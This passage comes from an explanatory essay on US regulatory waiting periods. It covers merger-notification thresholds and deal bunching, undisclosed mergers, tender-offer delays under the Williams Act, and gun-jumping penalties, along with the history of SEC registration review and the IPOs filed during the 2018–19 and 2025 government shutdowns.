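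The contracts indicate how firms kept the price down. In deals just below the threshold, buyers were more likely to agree to earnouts, to extend the liability insurance of the target's directors, and to absorb larger losses before claiming damages from the seller for breach of contract. These terms are worth money to a seller but do not appear in the price, and buyers paid lower premiums in these deals. The target's chief executive was also more likely to stay on, which made the earnout more likely to pay out.

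These deals were more likely than others to join companies in the same industry, particularly if both were in the same state and the industry had few competitors. After the deals, gross margins rose at the buyers and their competitors, as did the prices of products that both sold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found no such increases after similar deals that had gone through review. The agencies may have stopped or changed the harmful deals above the threshold. The firms with the most harmful plans may also have tried hardest to stay below it, in which case the comparison overstates the effect of review.

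Cunningham, Ederer and Ma found similar clustering in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), a study of drug companies that buy a smaller developer to shut down a competing project. They could not observe the buyers' motives, so they tracked the acquired drug projects and found that those overlapping with the buyer's own products were less likely to continue. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer" acquisitions. These deals, which antitrust officials would have had the most reason to challenge, occurred disproportionately just below the notification threshold.

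### Where the pile-up disappears

Aggarwal and Baxamusa found no pile-up below the threshold in deals between companies with publicly traded shares, even among 152 mergers between competitors. They did find one for private targets, as Kepler, Naiker and Stewart had. Aggarwal and Baxamusa argue that a listed company's value is hard to manipulate. It has a market price, usually a more independent board, and shareholders who vote on the sale, so its managers cannot easily accept a low offer in return for favors. Premiums for listed targets just below the threshold were in fact about 8.5% higher than for those just above it. Buyers may also have had less reason to stay below the threshold. The sale of a listed company is public anyway, so avoiding a filing would save the buyer a fee and a wait but hide very little.

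Notice does not appear to have deterred many buyers of listed companies. If it had, there should have been a gap in deals just above the filing threshold. There was no such gap, and firms did not withdraw deals there noticeably more often.

Not having to file may have affected how companies behaved after their mergers. Aggarwal and Baxamusa compared 104 mergers up to $10 million below the filing threshold with 97 up to $10 million above it. Companies that did not have to file made larger cuts to research spending, patenting and investment. In a separate analysis of census data, exempt buyers were 21 percentage points more likely to close a target's workplace within three years. Aggarwal and Baxamusa suggest that officials keep watching a firm after it files, which restrains the firm even if they let its merger through.

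Aggarwal and Baxamusa tested this idea on companies that made several acquisitions. A buyer's exempt deals showed more signs of weakened competition if they came before its first reported deal than if they came after. They acknowledge that buyers choose the order of their acquisitions, so something other than official attention could explain the difference. The idea also assumes that one filing can change how a buyer behaves later, even though about nine in ten filings lead to no investigation. Still, this is some of the only evidence that notice might change a firm's behavior after the waiting period ends.

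Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *Serial Acquisitions in Tech*, found no bunching among technology deals from 2010 to 2023. This is weaker evidence against Kepler, Naiker and Stewart than it seems, because only 24% of the 57,804 deals had a published value, and a deal arranged to escape attention may well be among the rest. Technology companies often own little besides software and patents, so many deals for them may have been exempt from filing well above the main threshold, though Jin and colleagues say their results also hold when they use the higher threshold.

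In 2025, John Mayo and Robert Press examined whether the 2001 exemption led firms to choose deals below the threshold to avoid scrutiny, according to the Georgetown Center for Business and Public Policy's *Mayo and Press Article on “Stealth Consolidation” Published in IJIO*. Jin and colleagues cite their article as showing that the exemption had this effect.

### Keeping deals quiet

Once a deal is exempt from filing, the main danger for the firms is that officials will read about it. In Barrios and Wollmann's account, announcing a profitable merger raises the share price at once, which benefits shareholders who plan to sell soon. If managers say nothing, the price rises only as the profits arrive, but officials are less likely to notice the deal. Silence should therefore be most attractive when the target is a competitor, since officials are most likely to challenge those mergers.

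US accounting rules make it possible to estimate how much firms spend on deals they never announce. A listed company must report the total cash it spent on acquisitions each year, even if it never names the companies it bought. If it spent $60 million and announced a single $25 million deal, its unannounced deals cost $35 million. By adding up these differences, Barrios and Wollmann found $2.3 trillion of undisclosed mergers between 2002 and 2016, which was over 30% of all mergers by value and 77% by number. Many of these deals were probably too small to interest investors, so the total does not measure how much firms were hiding from the agencies.

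Wollmann therefore looked at whether firms withheld merger prices more often once doing so became more useful. Before 2001, the agencies already knew about most deals above $15 million from the notices, so a firm gained little by not publishing the price. After the exemption, the number of mergers with unpublished values grew by nearly 50% relative to mergers with published ones. Among the mergers with unpublished values, those between competitors also increased sharply relative to the rest.

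Wollmann concludes that firms left deal values unpublished at least partly for strategic reasons, but these trends alone do not prove it. Most of the unpublished values he could work out were between about $10 million and $100 million. If the exemption led to more small mergers, and firms rarely publish the price of a small merger, the group of deals with unpublished values would have grown even if no firm was withholding prices strategically. The 10% disclosure rule described earlier provides firmer evidence because it allows a comparison between deals of nearly the same size relative to the buyer.

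Missing prices also affect the main study of the 2001 exemption, which left out about 60% of mergers because their values were not published. With those mergers included, Wollmann estimates that exempt mergers between competitors involved more than $658 billion of output from the 2001 amendment to 2011, more than half of it from deals with unpublished values. This total includes mergers that firms would have attempted without the exemption.

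### What firms are trying to avoid

Bunching alone cannot show whether firms are avoiding the cost of filing, the wait or a lawsuit, but each motive would produce a different pattern.

| What the firm wants to avoid | Which deals should gather below the threshold | Would the firm keep an exempt deal quiet for this reason? |
|---|---|---|
| The fee and the form | Any deal close to the line | No, because an exempt deal has neither |
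| The 30-day wait | Urgent deals in any industry | No, because an exempt deal can close at once |
| A lawsuit | Deals between close competitors | Yes, because the agencies can still sue |

The fee and the form cost too little to explain much of the avoidance. The lowest fee is about 0.03% of the price of a deal at the threshold. The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), a trade group report, cites an FTC estimate of 105 hours for the longer form that the court struck down. Even at $1,000 an hour, that would have cost $105,000, less than 0.1% of the price. A buyer might trim a $134 million offer slightly to save that much, but would be unlikely to change the insurance, the earnout and the founder's job.

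The wait is harder to rule out as a motive. Another bidder could appear during those 30 days, or important employees could leave. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found that bunching was more common among competitors, and there is no obvious reason for those deals to be more urgent than others. But as with the 2001 exemption, competitors may also have feared the longer wait that a second request brings.

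Firms' silence about exempt deals reveals more about their motives, because they have no fee or waiting period left to avoid. A firm may have commercial reasons to keep a price private, but those do not explain why buyers near the 10% threshold shifted away from buying companies in their own industry when they had to report the purchase. Like the 2001 results, this evidence suggests that firms fear notice mainly because of what the agencies can do with the information.

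Bunching is also weak evidence of how strongly review affects a firm's plans. The buyer that cuts its price from $138 million to $133 million still carries out the same merger, with the same effect on customers. And adjusting the price only avoids filing when a deal is already close to the threshold. A buyer can't get a listed company worth $2 billion for $130 million, so it has to file and wait unless another exemption applies.

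## What the delay itself does

Takeover bids are better than merger review for studying the effect of waiting alone, because the agency that receives a merger notice can sue. In a tender offer, a bidder offers to buy a listed company's shares directly from its shareholders at a stated price, whether or not the company's managers agree. Since 1968, the Williams Act has required bidders to disclose their plans and leave the offer open for a minimum time. The SEC enforces these rules but does not judge whether a bid is good. If the wait changes what bidders do, it is probably because of how other private parties use the time.

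### Time for rivals and managers

SEC rules now keep most offers open for at least 20 business days. A bidder seeking control must disclose any plan to liquidate the company, sell its assets or merge it with another, according to *State Regulation of Takeovers and Shareholder Wealth* (Schumann, 1987). If shareholders offer more shares than the bidder wants, the bidder must buy the same proportion of each shareholder's offered shares, so nobody gains by rushing to accept. Manuel Cohen, the SEC's chairman in 1967, supported the bill because it would inform investors "without unduly hindering tender offers," according to a letter in the archive of the SEC Historical Society (1985).

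Managers who oppose a bid can also use the time to look for a friendlier buyer or to sue over an alleged misstatement in the bidder's disclosure, which may delay the bid further. Virginia already had a takeover law when the Williams Act passed, and within ten years 35 other states had passed their own. These laws gave managers more power to delay or prevent a bid. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law in 1982.

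Rival bidders can also use the delay. *The Economic Effects of Federal and State Regulations of Cash Tender Offers* (Jarrell and Bradley, 1980) treats a quick, secret takeover as the reward for research. In an invented example, a company has 10 million shares trading at $20. A bidder spends $15 million studying the company and concludes that the shares would be worth $30 under new management. If the bidder can buy them all quickly at $24, it gains $60 million, or $45 million after research costs.

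Now suppose the bidder has to publish its plan and wait. A rival reads the plan, does little research of its own, and works out that it could make the shares worth $29. The first bidder must pay slightly more than $29 to win, which leaves it less than $10 million to cover the $15 million it spent on research. A bidder that expected this would never have started the research. In the earlier inequality, this loss is part of D, the cost of disclosure, but D is large only because the waiting time, T, is long enough for a rival to respond.

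### What happened to takeover prices

Jarrell and Bradley compared the premiums (the amount by which a bid exceeds the earlier market price) in tender offers made before and after the rules. Schumann reports that they found an increase of 20% from the Williams Act and another 20% from the state laws. Margaret Guerin-Calvert, Robert McGuckin and Frederick Warren-Boulton later repeated the comparison and found effects of similar size. They also found that contests with more than one bidder had become much more common, as the theory predicts.

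Both studies covered only takeover attempts that took place, so neither could count the bids that nobody made. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk argued in 1982 that the wait helps shareholders, because an auction sends the company to whoever values it most and deters few bidders. In the invented example, the premium rises from $4 a share to about $9. If research costs and the strength of rivals vary, some bids will still be made. Shareholders as a group gain if at least 45 of every 100 bids still take place and lose if fewer do, so higher premiums alone don't show whether shareholders gained.

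An auction is not always an improvement, even in theory. *Using Auction Theory to Inform Takeover Regulation* (1991) concludes that the right rule depends on the kind of auction, the state's goals, and whether the target's managers can generally be trusted.

There is also some doubt about whether the Williams Act caused the higher premiums. Nathan and O'Keefe (1989) found in *The rise in takeover premiums* that premiums from 1974 to 1985 were about double those from 1963 to 1973. The increase came in 1974, six years after the Act, and still appeared after they allowed for the business cycle and a possible long-term trend. Premiums also rose in mergers paid for with shares, which are not tender offers, and when companies bought back their own stock.

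The spread of state laws might explain part of a rise in the 1970s. Merger premiums might have followed tender-offer premiums, since a buyer can often choose between the two methods. Neither explanation works well for buybacks, where nobody is competing for control of the company. The 20% figures therefore probably reflect something besides the effect of the rules. The increase in rival bidders is better evidence for the effect of delay because it matches the proposed mechanism, although a busier takeover market could have produced some of it.

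Another problem is that the rules require disclosure and delay together. The Cato Institute's *1980s Takeover Boom Government Regulation* calls them "disclosure and delay" rules. A rival needs both, because it can't use the disclosed plan once the shares have changed hands.

### A wait of five years

Schumann looked for deterred bids by studying a 1985 New York law. Under the law, anyone who bought 20% of a New York company without its board's advance approval had to wait five years before merging with it or selling its assets. Bidders often borrowed the purchase price and repaid part of it by selling some of the company's assets. The law would force them to pay interest on the whole debt for five years.

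Schumann's 1988 working paper, also titled *State Regulation of Takeovers and Shareholder Wealth*, describes the test, which followed the share prices of 94 companies subject to the law, most of them not the target of any bid. If investors agreed with Bebchuk, these shares should have risen on news of the law, since a future bidder would have to pay more. Instead, over the three days around the announcement of the governor's bill, they fell by 0.96% relative to what the wider market's movement would predict, a loss of about $1.2 billion. The same shares had risen by 0.76% when the governor vetoed an earlier bill, though that result is statistically weaker.

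Investors evidently thought the law would cost shareholders more in lost bids and protected managers than it would add in premiums. This supports Jarrell and Bradley, but it is weak evidence about a 20-day wait, because the New York rule, though formally a delay, was long enough to come close to giving the target's board an effective veto.

A cleaner test of a short wait may now be possible. In April 2026, an order from SEC staff (2026) cut the minimum offer period from 20 business days to 10 for some fixed-price, all-cash offers that the target has already agreed to. If a rival makes a public bid after the offer begins, the first bidder must keep its offer open for at least 20 business days from the start. The 20-day minimum still applies to hostile bids.

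Waiting exposes bidders to market swings even if nobody challenges the bid, and the SEC staff wanted to reduce that exposure. But a rival may now have only 10 business days to appear before the offer can close. Debevoise's *SEC Exemptive Order Reduces Minimum Tender Offer Period* (2026) also asks whether that gives investors enough time to read the documents. If fewer rivals appear under the shorter period, the drop will be a fair measure of the effect of the 10 days removed. The comparison will not be perfect, because bidders choose whether to use the shorter period and the order also makes them announce some information faster.

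### Why merging firms give the agencies more time

In merger review, by contrast, firms often agree to wait longer than the law requires. Under the FTC's *Model Timing Agreement* (2019), merging parties promise to wait 60 to 90 days after complying with a second request, instead of the usual 30. They must also give 30 days' notice before certifying that they have complied, according to the National Law Review. The Justice Department's model agreement sets the wait at 60 days and requires 10 days' notice before closing.

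In return, the parties get an easier investigation but no promise of approval. The FTC's model agreement does not bind the agency, which can still sue after the agreed date. Jones Day's *US Antitrust Agencies Introduce Reforms* (2019) explains that the agency will narrow its document requests and take fewer depositions (interviews under oath). If the parties refuse the agreement, the staff have to prepare as though they must be in court within 30 days, and have less time to discuss a settlement.

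The earlier hypothetical example shows why this is often worthwhile for a firm. Waiting costs the firm $50,000 a day, so an extra 30 days would cost $1.5 million and an extra 60 days would cost $3 million. A challenge would cost $60 million. The firm should agree to 30 more days if they lower the chance of a challenge by more than 2.5 percentage points, and to 60 more days if they lower it by more than 5, even before counting the savings on documents and lawyers.

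Firms can also give the agency more time at the start. Under the merger rules, a buyer can withdraw its notice before the first 30 days end and file again within two business days, which starts a new 30-day period. It can do this once without paying a second fee, provided the deal has not materially changed. Firms do it to give officials who still have questions on day 30 an alternative to a second request, which can take most of a year. (Foreign investors also withdraw and refile with CFIUS.)

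On the 2025 figures given earlier, a firm under initial investigation faced about a 22% risk of a second request. If a second request adds 10 months, then by a rough calculation refiling is worth the extra 30 days when it cuts that risk by at least 10 percentage points, to about 12% or less. A firm might well expect such a drop if its deal raises a simple question, but probably not if it is buying its closest competitor.

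In both arrangements, firms accept a definite delay to reduce the risk of something worse. A long merger review therefore does not always mean that the statutory window is burdensome, because the parties agreed to part of the delay. They would have much less reason to agree if the agency could neither sue nor extend the wait on its own.

### Letters after the window closed

In August 2021, the FTC began warning some firms that the end of the waiting period did not mean the end of the investigation. Holly Vedova, who then led the FTC's competition bureau, said the agency could not keep up with the number of filings. According to MLex's (2021) summary of her announcement, firms that had not been fully investigated could close their deals "at their own risk."

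Steptoe's *The FTC Inserts More Uncertainty Into the HSR Review Process* points out that the letters did not change the law. But a letter saying that FTC staff are still looking at your merger is more worrying than a general rule that the agency may sue someday. A firm that received one could close the merger and risk having to separate the companies later, or keep waiting with no set end to the uncertainty.

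By March 2022, the FTC had sent more than 50 of these letters, according to Commissioner Noah Phillips (Mondaq, 2022). The agency does not appear to have published how many recipients closed their deals anyway, and it is unclear whether it still sends the letters. That count would be useful because the letters come close to an experiment. Recipients had already given notice and waited the required period, so the letter added only a warning. If most of them closed within days, an official objection without a lawsuit would seem to have little effect. If many held off, the FTC could in effect extend the waiting period after it had legally expired.

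### Acting before the window closes

Firms sometimes don't wait. In January 2025, three oil producers agreed to pay $5.6 million over gun-jumping, the antitrust term for a buyer taking control before the waiting period ends. Verdun had agreed to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion. According to the FTC, EP let Verdun and its sister company, XCL, take over operating decisions during the waiting period. Mondaq's *The Toll of Non-Compliance* reports that the purchase agreement itself gave the buyers approval rights over EP's development and production.

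The $5.68 million penalty was the largest in the US for gun-jumping, well above the $3.5 million that Legends Hospitality had agreed to pay a few months earlier, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses Record Gun Jumping Penalty Secured by FTC* (2025). Mondaq's *FTC Secures Record USD5.68 Million Gun-Jumping Penalty* reports that the FTC alleged the violation lasted 94 days. EP paid half and the two buyers were jointly responsible for the rest.

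The duty to wait is thus enforceable even when nobody has shown that the merger itself is illegal. The total fine was about 0.4% of the price of the deal, which may not be enough to deter violations. At the current maximum daily rate, a year of violation costs $19.4 million, and a large merger could easily be worth more than that to the buyer. Most firms probably have other reasons to wait, including the risk of antagonizing the officials who will decide whether to sue.

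Penalties for failing to file properly can be much larger. The Justice Department sought more than $650 million from KKR before proposing the $250 million settlement, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). The heart-valve maker Edwards and a seller, Genesis MedTech, agreed to pay $12 million. Weil's *Mind the Threshold* reports that the FTC alleged they arranged their deal so that Edwards could buy two competing companies without waiting for clearance each time. The allegation suggests that the wait mattered to Edwards, but the purchase of two competitors was also likely to interest the agency.

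### When waiting matters

A short wait alone is most likely to deter a firm when its plan depends on surprise. A takeover bidder with nothing to fear from the SEC may still give up, because its advantage is knowing something that rivals do not, and the wait gives them time to find out. Even for takeovers, there is better evidence that delay attracted rival bidders than that it deterred initial ones. A very long wait can deter a firm even without rivals, as five years of interest payments probably did in New York.

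Outsiders can use the time only if they know about the plan and can respond to it. HSR filings are confidential, but the sale of a listed company is usually public, so another buyer can bid during the antitrust wait too. In a private sale with no other bidder and no antitrust problem, the 30-day wait is mostly a burden, which fits the small effect of the 2001 exemption on mergers between firms in different industries.

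## How a twenty-day wait changed securities disclosure

A company that sells new shares to the public also has to file and wait. In the Securities Act of 1933, Congress set a 20-day wait so that investors could study an offer before anyone could sell them the shares. Within months, officials were using the wait for a quite different purpose. Almost every company going public now gives up its right to proceed after 20 days and keeps revising its disclosure until the SEC's staff are satisfied.

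### The 1933 design

The Senate first approved a bill that would have let the government decide, based on the merits of each business, which companies could issue securities. But Congress chose a rival bill that only required companies to disclose the facts, as the law professor Alexander Platt recounts in *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure* (2024). James Landis, who drafted the section on timing and later chaired the SEC, wanted to protect companies from slow officials. If the agency did nothing, he wrote, "time should run in favor of the registrant." The House proposed a wait of 30 days, and a conference committee cut it to 20.

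The agency, which was the FTC until Congress created the SEC in 1934, could intervene only through the formal orders against materially faulty disclosure described earlier. Under Section 8, as it stands in the U.S. Code, if the agency wants to refuse a registration statement, it has to notify the company within ten days of the filing and offer a hearing within ten days after that. But it can issue a stop order at any time, even after the statement has taken effect. To decide whether a stop order is justified, it can demand the company's books and question people under oath.

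Legislators expected the agency's review to be brief. The House committee's report described it as a "preliminary check-up" for obvious departures from the law. According to the report, the wait was also meant to stop sellers from distributing an issue "before the investing public could digest the information demanded." Private parties were supposed to use the time to make up their own minds, as with the wait in takeover bids.

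### A wait with little to read

The Act gave investors time to read the prospectus, the part of the registration statement written for them, but did not make sure they had it. Until 1954, nobody could offer the securities during the wait. Sellers had to provide the prospectus only when they sent a written offer, the confirmation of a sale or the security itself, so many investors could receive it after they had agreed to buy. The SEC's *The Dissemination of ’33 Act Prospectuses*, a chapter of a 1969 study, quotes an English banker who called the document "a retrospectus."

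In late 1933, the FTC tried to fix this by letting underwriters, the firms that sell a new issue, circulate a preliminary prospectus to dealers, on the theory that it was not an offer. In 1954, Congress allowed offers, though not sales, during the wait. This gave sellers a reason to approach investors before the wait ended, but many still did not send them the preliminary prospectus. In a sample of companies' first public offerings from 1967, dealers received fewer than four copies each on average, and in several offerings they received none. Some underwriters gave copies only to institutional investors. The SEC study concluded that the problem "remains substantially unsolved."

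The wait did slow sales down. In a 1959 decision quoted in the SEC's *The “Gun Jumping” Problem*, the agency called this one of the Act's main purposes, because sellers had been rushing out new issues with literature that aroused interest but disclosed little. (In securities law, gun-jumping means promoting an issue too early, not taking control of a company too early.) But slowing a sale does little to help buyers who have nothing to read. The 1969 study proposed that underwriters normally be required to send out the preliminary prospectus at least 48 hours before the registration statement took effect. The SEC could insist on this because companies had come to depend on the agency for permission to start selling.

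### How the default turned round

When the Act took effect in July 1933, the FTC's new Securities Division had about a dozen employees. Accounts differ on how many registration statements arrived in the first batch, from 24 to more than 100. The staff told their director, Baldwin Bane, that every statement was materially deficient, and recommended formal proceedings against them all. Bane instead had them send each company a letter that listed the deficiencies and invited it to correct them, with the implied threat of formal action if it refused.

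Twenty days was rarely long enough for this exchange. Since any amendment normally restarted the count, Bane suggested that companies file a trivial change, the original "delaying amendment," to gain another 20 days. Once the staff were satisfied, the agency would "accelerate" the statement, letting it take effect without another 20-day wait after the last correction. Congress had considered giving the agency this power in 1933 but rejected it, although Bane had drafted the memorandum asking for it. Congress added acceleration to the Act in 1940.

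The modern process follows the same steps, except that a standard clause on the filing's cover has replaced Bane's trivial change. The staff and the company usually go through several rounds of comments and revisions before the SEC declares the statement effective.

| | As Congress wrote it in 1933 | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the staff look for | Obvious and material defects | Anything they think needs correcting or explaining |
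| How the agency gets changes | A refusal order or stop order, after a hearing | A letter |
| What happens if the staff do nothing | Sales may begin after 20 days | Sales may not begin |
| Who chooses the date | The statute | The company and the SEC, by agreement |

The wait soon grew longer. By 1945, the median registration statement took 30.5 days to become effective, and in 1960 Landis put the usual time at 40 to 60 days. Platt (2026), in a letter to the SEC, says that staff review now adds four or five months to the average initial public offering (IPO). The staff send four to six comment letters for each IPO, and the first raises 40 to 60 issues.

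The letters also affected which offerings went ahead. By 1936, companies had withdrawn registration statements covering about $300 million of securities, more than three times the amount the agency had blocked by formal order. Platt explains that some companies wanted to sell only if they could present the facts in a certain way or leave some of them out. A letter with no legal force of its own could therefore end an offering. But the agency could follow it with a stop order, so the threat of formal action backed its persuasion, as in merger review.

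### Why companies give up an automatic right

A company can remove the delaying language at any time. Davis Polk's *IPOs and other public offerings during the government shutdown* (2025) says that companies rarely do so because the SEC might issue a stop order if its staff have not finished their review. Stop orders are very uncommon. Among 32,312 registration statements filed from 1955 to 1971, Platt cites a count of 66 stop orders and 546 withdrawals by companies in response to comment letters. The threat may still deter companies, since the SEC has little need for stop orders when nearly everyone waits for the staff. A public accusation of faulty disclosure can also ruin an offering, even if the company then corrects the document.

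Companies also worry about private lawsuits. If the disclosure later turns out to be faulty, the lack of a review "adds fuel to the plaintiff's lawyer's claims," according to the Securities Law Blog (2019). The same article expresses doubt that this should matter much. The SEC does not vouch for a prospectus it has reviewed, and the prospectus must state this. A company whose share price collapses will probably face a lawsuit with or without a review.

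A more practical reason is that the company would have to set its share price 20 days ahead. Suppose it plans to sell 10 million shares at $20 each. If investors would have paid $24, the company raises $40 million less than it could have. If they will pay only $17, it has to lower the price, and the amendment starts another 20 days. The SEC's Rule 430A solves this problem by letting a company leave out the final price until after its registration statement takes effect. But the rule covers only statements that the SEC has "declared" effective. A company that relies on the automatic 20 days normally cannot use it, which makes that route much less attractive.

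Some companies may want the review. Since 2012, the JOBS Act has let certain companies submit their first draft confidentially, and the correspondence becomes public only if the offering goes ahead. Platt argues in his letter that startups now use the process to impress potential buyers of the whole company, who treat SEC review as a kind of certification. He reports that companies filing for an IPO withdraw twice as often as before the JOBS Act. Startups looking for a buyer don't account for all of that increase, because confidentiality also lets companies withdraw after revealing less to their competitors.

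Merging firms that give the antitrust agencies more time usually agree to a set number of extra days, while a company going public gives up the deadline for the SEC's review altogether. This gave the SEC an effective veto that Congress had not granted it in 1933. The voluntary AI review of 2026 has also become more binding in practice.

### Does the practice exceed section 8?

Platt argues that the letters were a radical departure from the system Congress had enacted. Section 8 lists the ways the agency may interfere with a registration statement, and a letter asking for revisions is not among them. Under a common rule of interpretation, a list of specific powers implies that there are no others. The formal powers cover only material errors, but the staff used letters to correct trivial ones. They also demanded information by letter, although the Act provided a formal examination for that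 purpose.

The Act's history supports this reading. Congress wanted a quick check and a predictable date, but the review became a careful examination with no fixed end. Landis later called the letters an "extra-legal development," and Bane conceded in 1939 that the Act did not specifically provide for an informal way to tell companies about errors.

The argument is strongest on acceleration, because Congress had specifically declined to grant that power and the agency used it anyway. The argument from the list of powers is less convincing. Section 8 doesn't stop officials from writing to a company or the company from amending its own filing. Bane's delaying amendment relied on the section's existing rule that an amendment restarts the count.

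Officials defended the letters as a kindness to companies. A stop order was public and damaging, Bane wrote, while a letter gave a company a chance to correct its statement first. In 1941, a committee appointed by the Attorney General also praised the practice for preventing hardship. Platt replies that the agency never had enough staff to bring formal cases against everyone who received a letter. Without the letters, perhaps five or ten of every 100 recipients would have faced formal proceedings, and the agency would have left the rest alone.

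This reply is persuasive about the burden on companies, but it leaves out the investors who would have bought shares relying on the uncorrected statements. Platt acknowledges that the letters made an underfunded program work and may have saved it. Through the letters, the lawyers and accountants who prepared the filings became the agency's partners and supplied expertise that its own staff lacked.

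Platt's argument is mainly about where the system came from. Congress designed a fixed wait with a limited power to intervene, and in practice a mid-level official turned it into something close to a licence. Platt does not claim that a court would have struck the practice down. Judges would have had difficulty reviewing an informal letter, and the 1940 amendment settled the matter by approving acceleration.

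### What the letters changed

Companies did change their documents. A 1939 dissertation by Robert Logan, which Platt cites, examined 171 registration statements that alcohol businesses filed between 1933 and 1937 and found that none took effect without an amendment. It is less clear whether investors learned much from the changes. Logan found that amendments often added so little information that the staff might have been citing deficiencies routinely. Jerome Frank, who chaired the SEC at the end of the decade, reportedly said he told staff to "ease up on picayune deficiencies" but could not make them do it.

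Modern studies look for effects on investors, often by measuring underpricing, the gap between a company's IPO price and the higher price at which its shares start trading. Investors who know little about a company tend to demand a discount, so better disclosure should narrow the gap. According to Platt, studies have found that SEC comments reduce neither underpricing nor the number of securities class actions. He argues that investment banks, auditors and lawyers already have strong reasons to get the facts out before an IPO, which leaves the SEC staff little to add.

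The lack of an effect is difficult to interpret. Staff probably write more comments on filings with more problems, and those companies would also be more likely to have uncertain prices and later lawsuits. The letters could therefore do some good and still appear useless in such a comparison. Because the staff review essentially every IPO, researchers have no ordinary group of unreviewed IPOs to compare with the reviewed ones. Platt has also argued for abolishing the review, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog and in his letter, so his summary of the evidence is not neutral.

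Platt does accept that staff review improves listed companies' annual reports, where private incentives are weaker. Companies do not have to wait for the SEC before publishing these reports. The staff send comments afterwards, and companies still respond. Review therefore seems to improve annual reports without a waiting period, although the SEC can still take enforcement action against a company that ignores the comments.

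The letters probably mattered more in the early decades, when investors seldom sued. Platt found congressional testimony showing that only 32 cases were filed from 1933 to 1951 under section 11, which makes companies and others liable for false registration statements. In a recent period, 10% to 20% of companies that went public faced class actions. The risk of a lawsuit now gives a company good reason to be careful even if no official reads its filing.

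### Did the Act help investors?

An older dispute concerns the Securities Act as a whole. In 1964, the economist George Stigler compared new shares issued from 1923 to 1928 with those issued from 1949 to 1955. Relative to the rest of the market, the later shares did not do much better for investors on average. Stigler concluded that registration had done little to improve the quality of new issues. But results varied less from one issue to the next after the Act, which his critics took as a sign that investors were better informed.

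In 1989, Carol Simon examined stock issues from 1926 to 1939, grouping them by where they traded and whether the company had a track record. Average returns barely changed after the Act for shares on the New York Stock Exchange, where investors already had access to a good deal of information. Returns improved for new companies on smaller exchanges. Investors had badly overpaid for those shares before the Act, but on average they no longer did afterwards. The spread of returns also narrowed, as in Stigler's data.

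Simon's finding is a good reason to think that the Act helped the investors who had known least. It provides almost no evidence about the effect of the 20-day wait, because the Act introduced compulsory disclosure and new liability at the same time as the wait, and Bane's letters began as soon as it took effect. Any of these could have produced the improvement. The narrower spread could also mean that the Act deterred the riskiest companies from selling shares to the public, rather than that the remaining companies disclosed more useful information. Isolating the effect of the wait would require a comparison with companies that made the same disclosures under the same liability but could sell at once.

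### Two government shutdowns

Government shutdowns offer nearly the reverse comparison, with a wait but no reviewer. During the shutdown of 2018–19, probably no more than 300 of the SEC's roughly 4,400 employees were at work, according to Euromoney's *Living without the SEC*. The agency reminded companies that they could still use the automatic route, but few did. Bloomberg Law's *SEC's 'Make IPOs Great Again' Plan Hits Shutdown Stumbling Block* reports that the SEC approved no IPOs in those 35 days.

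The biotechnology company Gossamer Bio was the best-known exception. On January 23, 2019, it amended its registration statement for a $230 million IPO, named a price and started the 20-day count. It warned investors that it might have to correct the prospectus, and that a stop order might prevent it from using the prospectus at all. The government reopened two days later.

The 2025 shutdown lasted 43 days, and this time the SEC made the automatic route easier. On October 9, its staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that used the pricing rule without a declaration from the SEC. A company could now file with a price range, wait 20 days and then set the final price. Fenwick's *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* notes that companies no longer needed a last amendment to add the price, which would have restarted the 20-day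 wait. Lynn (2025), in *Government Shutdown Registration Statements*, calls the change notable and says he had not expected it.

In *Taking the Plunge*, Cleary Gottlieb lawyers Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee (2025) counted the companies that took this route by searching the two main forms that US and foreign companies use to register shares.

| | 2018–19 shutdown | 2025 shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 35 days | 43 days |
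| Could a company leave out the final price? | No | Yes, from October 9 |
| Filings found that used the 20-day rule | 23 in 34 days | 132 in 37 days |
| Outcome | None known to have taken effect | Several offerings closed and began trading |

The daily rate was about five times as high in 2025. Relief from the pricing rule is a likely reason. If so, companies normally avoid the automatic route partly because it is inconvenient, not only because they fear the SEC. Other things had also changed, including public encouragement from the SEC's leadership. The earlier shutdown was also so short that the 20 days would end before the government reopened only if a company filed in the first two weeks, over the holidays.

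Even in 2025, the vast majority of filings on these forms kept the delaying language. Of the 132 that dropped it, 51 let existing investors resell shares they had bought privately, 30 were traditional IPOs, 20 were IPOs of shell companies that raise money to buy a business, and 10 were for additional share sales by companies that were already public. Wang and colleagues note that most of the IPOs were small offerings, many of them by companies in niche markets.

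Some larger companies also took the risk. MapLight, a California biotechnology company, filed with a single fixed price on October 6, three days before the SEC relaxed the pricing rule. Its registration statement took effect after 20 days, and it then priced its IPO. Insurance Journal's *Shutdown Stalemate Brings IPO Holdouts Off the Sidelines* (2025) reports that the software company Navan and the electric-aircraft maker Beta Technologies were then among seven companies planning to list by the 20-day route. These companies also had a deadline, because their second-quarter accounts would be out of date on November 12, according to IFR's *US IPO market hacks the government shutdown*, and the SEC would then have had to review newer figures before they could go public.

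Bloomberg Law's *Most US IPOs Remain In Limbo Despite SEC’s Shutdown Fix* (2025) reported that advisers had predicted the new guidance would produce a handful of listings at most. They were about right for larger companies. JD Supra's *Capital Markets Update* (2026) reports that the accounting firm PwC counted eight IPOs priced during the shutdown. The SEC had cleared three early-October IPOs before the shutdown began, so if PwC included them, only five of the eight depended on the 20-day rule. PwC's count seems to leave out the smallest offerings, since the IPOs it recorded that year raised an average of more than $460 million.

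### The reviewers who stayed at work

While the SEC's staff were away, Nasdaq, lawyers and auditors were still checking companies. Nasdaq said it would list a company with unresolved SEC comments only if the company had substantially completed the comment process before the shutdown and accepted any remaining comments. It would also consider whether the company's lawyers and auditor were willing to state that the company had fully dealt with those comments. A company that had not yet received comments could not expect a listing, although Nasdaq suggested it might reconsider if the shutdown dragged on. Davis Polk expected the New York Stock Exchange to take a similar view.

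A company needed its auditor's consent to use the audit report, and it needed underwriters willing to sell the shares. In late October, Davis Polk said it did not yet know of any IPO team comfortable going ahead with many SEC comments outstanding, or without any SEC review. About 73% of the filings that Wang and colleagues found were amendments, which suggests that many of these companies had already answered SEC comments. MapLight had probably resolved most or all of its comments too, according to *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)* (2025).

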